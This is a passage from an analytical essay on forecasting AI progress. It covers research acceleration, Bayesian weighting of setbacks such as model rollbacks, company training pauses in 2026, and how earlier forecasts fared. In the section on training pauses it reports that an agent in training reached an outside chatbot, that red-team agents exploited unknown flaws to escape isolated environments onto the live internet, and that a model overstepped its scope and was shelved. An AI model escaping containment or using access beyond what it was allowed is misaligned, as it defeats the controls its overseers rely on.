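which equals 2 when *s* is about 55%. Even infinitely fast AI on that same 55% would raise the speed-up only to 2.2. Further acceleration would have to come mainly from AI taking over more of the remaining work. The self-ratings come from informal polls and may be much too high, in which case the remaining share is smaller than this calculation implies.

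In September, Narayanan had made a similar argument about an Anthropic chart of how much of its research Claude leads. He wrote that delegating tasks differs from automating them, and that neither guarantees faster progress or recursive self-improvement. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. Anthropic's highest level of automation was still at 0%. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August essay whose title says that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan gives this limitation little weight in his own argument, because he thinks developers could soon overcome such limitations.

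In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research will sustain itself. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. He still expects very rapid progress and says he could be wrong.

METR's finding applies mainly to benchmark scores and the automation of research. The scores measure average success on well-specified tasks, so even if they are improving twice as fast, that does not show that reliability is too.

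### New failures on harder work

Some failures appear because people trust agents with more. OpenAI comes closest to this view, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. An agent that cannot work for hours or find a security flaw has no opportunity to break into another company during a test. OpenAI had also withdrawn an earlier model, built for long tasks, from internal use and then restored it to a limited group. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company said of that model that "deployment reveals behaviors" that tests miss.

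This reading also explains why users may see no improvement. Suppose a manager gives an agent longer and longer jobs until one in ten fails, and lengthens them again whenever the agent improves. The manager will always see one job in ten fail, even if the length of the jobs doubles every year. Users would therefore expect a steady failure rate whether the technology had stalled or was improving quickly. To tell which is happening, they would have to track the length of the jobs or repeat a fixed set of old ones.

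The danger of this reading is that every failure can count as a sign of progress. To be testable, it has to predict that failures on old tasks will become rarer while new kinds appear on harder ones. GPT-6.1 Astra fits that prediction reasonably well, since it overstepped while working on harder tasks. GPT-6 Luna does not fit, because its health scores fell on the same questions. Claude Code does not fit either, because it got worse at work its users had been giving it for months.

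### How much a setback should count

Evidence should move a forecast only as far as it is likelier under one hypothesis than under another. Take two hypotheses, that reliability is stalling and that it is keeping pace with capability. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of stalling after = odds before × P(evidence if stalling) / P(evidence if keeping pace).

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds. All the probabilities in the middle columns are invented.

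| Observation over one year | If stalling | If keeping pace | Probability of stalling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one major rollback | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| No major rollback | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| No growth in the 80% horizon | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Growth in the 80% horizon | 0.60 | 0.95 | 39% |

A rollback should hardly change the forecast, because companies that ship updates every few weeks will occasionally withdraw one under either hypothesis. With these numbers, 39 independent years with a rollback would provide as much evidence as one year without growth in the 80% horizon. A year without a rollback would be more informative than a year with one, provided companies would have disclosed any rollback.

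A forecast should also take a setback and its repair into account together. Suppose OpenAI had a 50% chance of shelving a model like GPT-6.1 Astra if reliability was stalling, and a 30% chance if it was keeping pace. Starting from even odds, the shelving alone would raise the probability of stalling to 63%. Suppose also that the chance of releasing a successor within two months, with most of the scope faults apparently fixed, was 40% if reliability was stalling and 70% if it was keeping pace. Together, the two events would leave the probability of stalling at 49%. Someone who read only the September headlines would therefore have changed their forecast much more than someone who waited until November.

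How much a setback should delay a forecast date depends on what is being forecast. Suppose that if reliability stalled, unsupervised high-stakes use would arrive eight years later, but a certain benchmark score only one year later. The rollback then delays the expected date of high-stakes use by about six weeks and that of the benchmark score by about five days. The year without growth delays the first date by about three years and the second by about five months.

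METR's 80% time horizon grew sharply in early 2026, which is evidence against a general stall, but OpenAI's internal figures leave open whether progress on real work has stalled.

Evidence about the highest levels of reliability will arrive late. Kim, Gu and colleagues write in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that precisely estimating how often a highly reliable model fails takes a prohibitive number of runs. Until testers find methods that need fewer runs, forecasters will be tempted to rely on incident reports, which are easier to find but are a much weaker guide to the failure rate because their number grows with use.

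### Training pauses as a brake

A setback can also slow progress directly, by making a company stop work. In the second half of 2026 this happened several times.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
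| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |

OpenAI paused parts of its development in the summer after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before done this over safety. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, though, it announced that an internal model in training since 28 August had shown unprecedented performance on its benchmarks.

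The autumn pause began after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training had been running again for nearly seven weeks when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

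OpenAI has resumed training its frontier models, now without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models practise on indexed and cached web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not specify which improvements would justify restoring access. The company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Agents trained only on stored pages may be less dependable on live ones, but nobody has published a test of this.

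Such pauses are hard to see in a trend. OpenAI's two main pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped for those 25 days, a time horizon that doubles every four months would have ended up 13% shorter than without the pauses. METR's confidence intervals for recent models are far too wide to reveal a difference that small. Progress also did not stop completely, because OpenAI continued other research.

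No measured trend slowed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs in July, in August or September, and in September or October. METR measured the doubled pace using models from those months. According to thezvi, including the recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. OpenAI has no comparable outside measurement. The results also cannot show how fast either company would have moved without the pauses.

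Permanent safeguards may delay AI progress more than a single pause would. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run models, not update them). If the supply of inference compute triples every year, a rate chosen here for illustration, this overhead amounts to a one-off delay of about two months. Monitoring would lower the rate of progress only if it took a growing share of that compute.

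Frequent pauses would also slow progress. If a company lost 25 days in every quarter and made no progress during them, a doubling time of 4 months would become 5.5 months. OpenAI expects the risks of training to grow with capability, which suggests that such frequent pauses could happen.

A coordinated slowdown could have a much larger effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in September, while METR was measuring his company's acceleration. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Whether governments and companies agree to slow down depends on politics, so it can't be forecast from the trend in benchmark scores.

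### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often expected too little of benchmark scores and too much of everyday use.

Speech recognition is an example of forecasts ignoring a persistent failure. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that he and many colleagues in the 1990s believed natural spoken dialogue with machines was only a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. In a collection of Bill Gates's predictions, speech recognition was to become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. The technology that finally met these expectations was completely different from the one the forecasters had been extending. The machines' repeated failures in ordinary conversation would have been a better guide to progress than the predicted dates.

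Marcus took the opposite view in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall," an article published in *Nautilus* in March 2022. The title has fared badly as a forecast of what models would be able to do, since their time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours. But the article also proposed combining neural networks with explicit rules, and Marcus regards today's harnesses as proof that he was right. Hallucination, the failure he has stressed most, has persisted, though it is much rarer.

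In August 2023 Marcus asked whether generative AI might be a financial dud, and soon afterwards warned that OpenAI would lose its lead, prices would fall and profits would be hard to find. Revenue has grown far too quickly to call demand a dud. But competition did intensify, and Marcus writes that profits are still hard to find. His forecasts about competition have held up much better than the forecast in the title of his *Nautilus* article.

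Other forecasts failed because people assumed that a new capability would quickly change the world outside the benchmark. Narayanan recalls that in 2025 many people expected an explosion of software once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is still unclear.

Forecasts of benchmark results, by contrast, have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts on AI, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Naam agrees that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress, and sees this as a reason to doubt his own scepticism. Even people close to the subject were surprised in November. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic,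 and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

Such examples give a reason to distrust narrow forecast ranges, but they are not a systematic record, because people remember striking successes and failures and forget ordinary forecasts. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, said that anyone with a firm timetable for self-improving AI seems to him "deluded or selling something". He added that some of the most aggressive suppositions of 10 or 15 years ago have come true.
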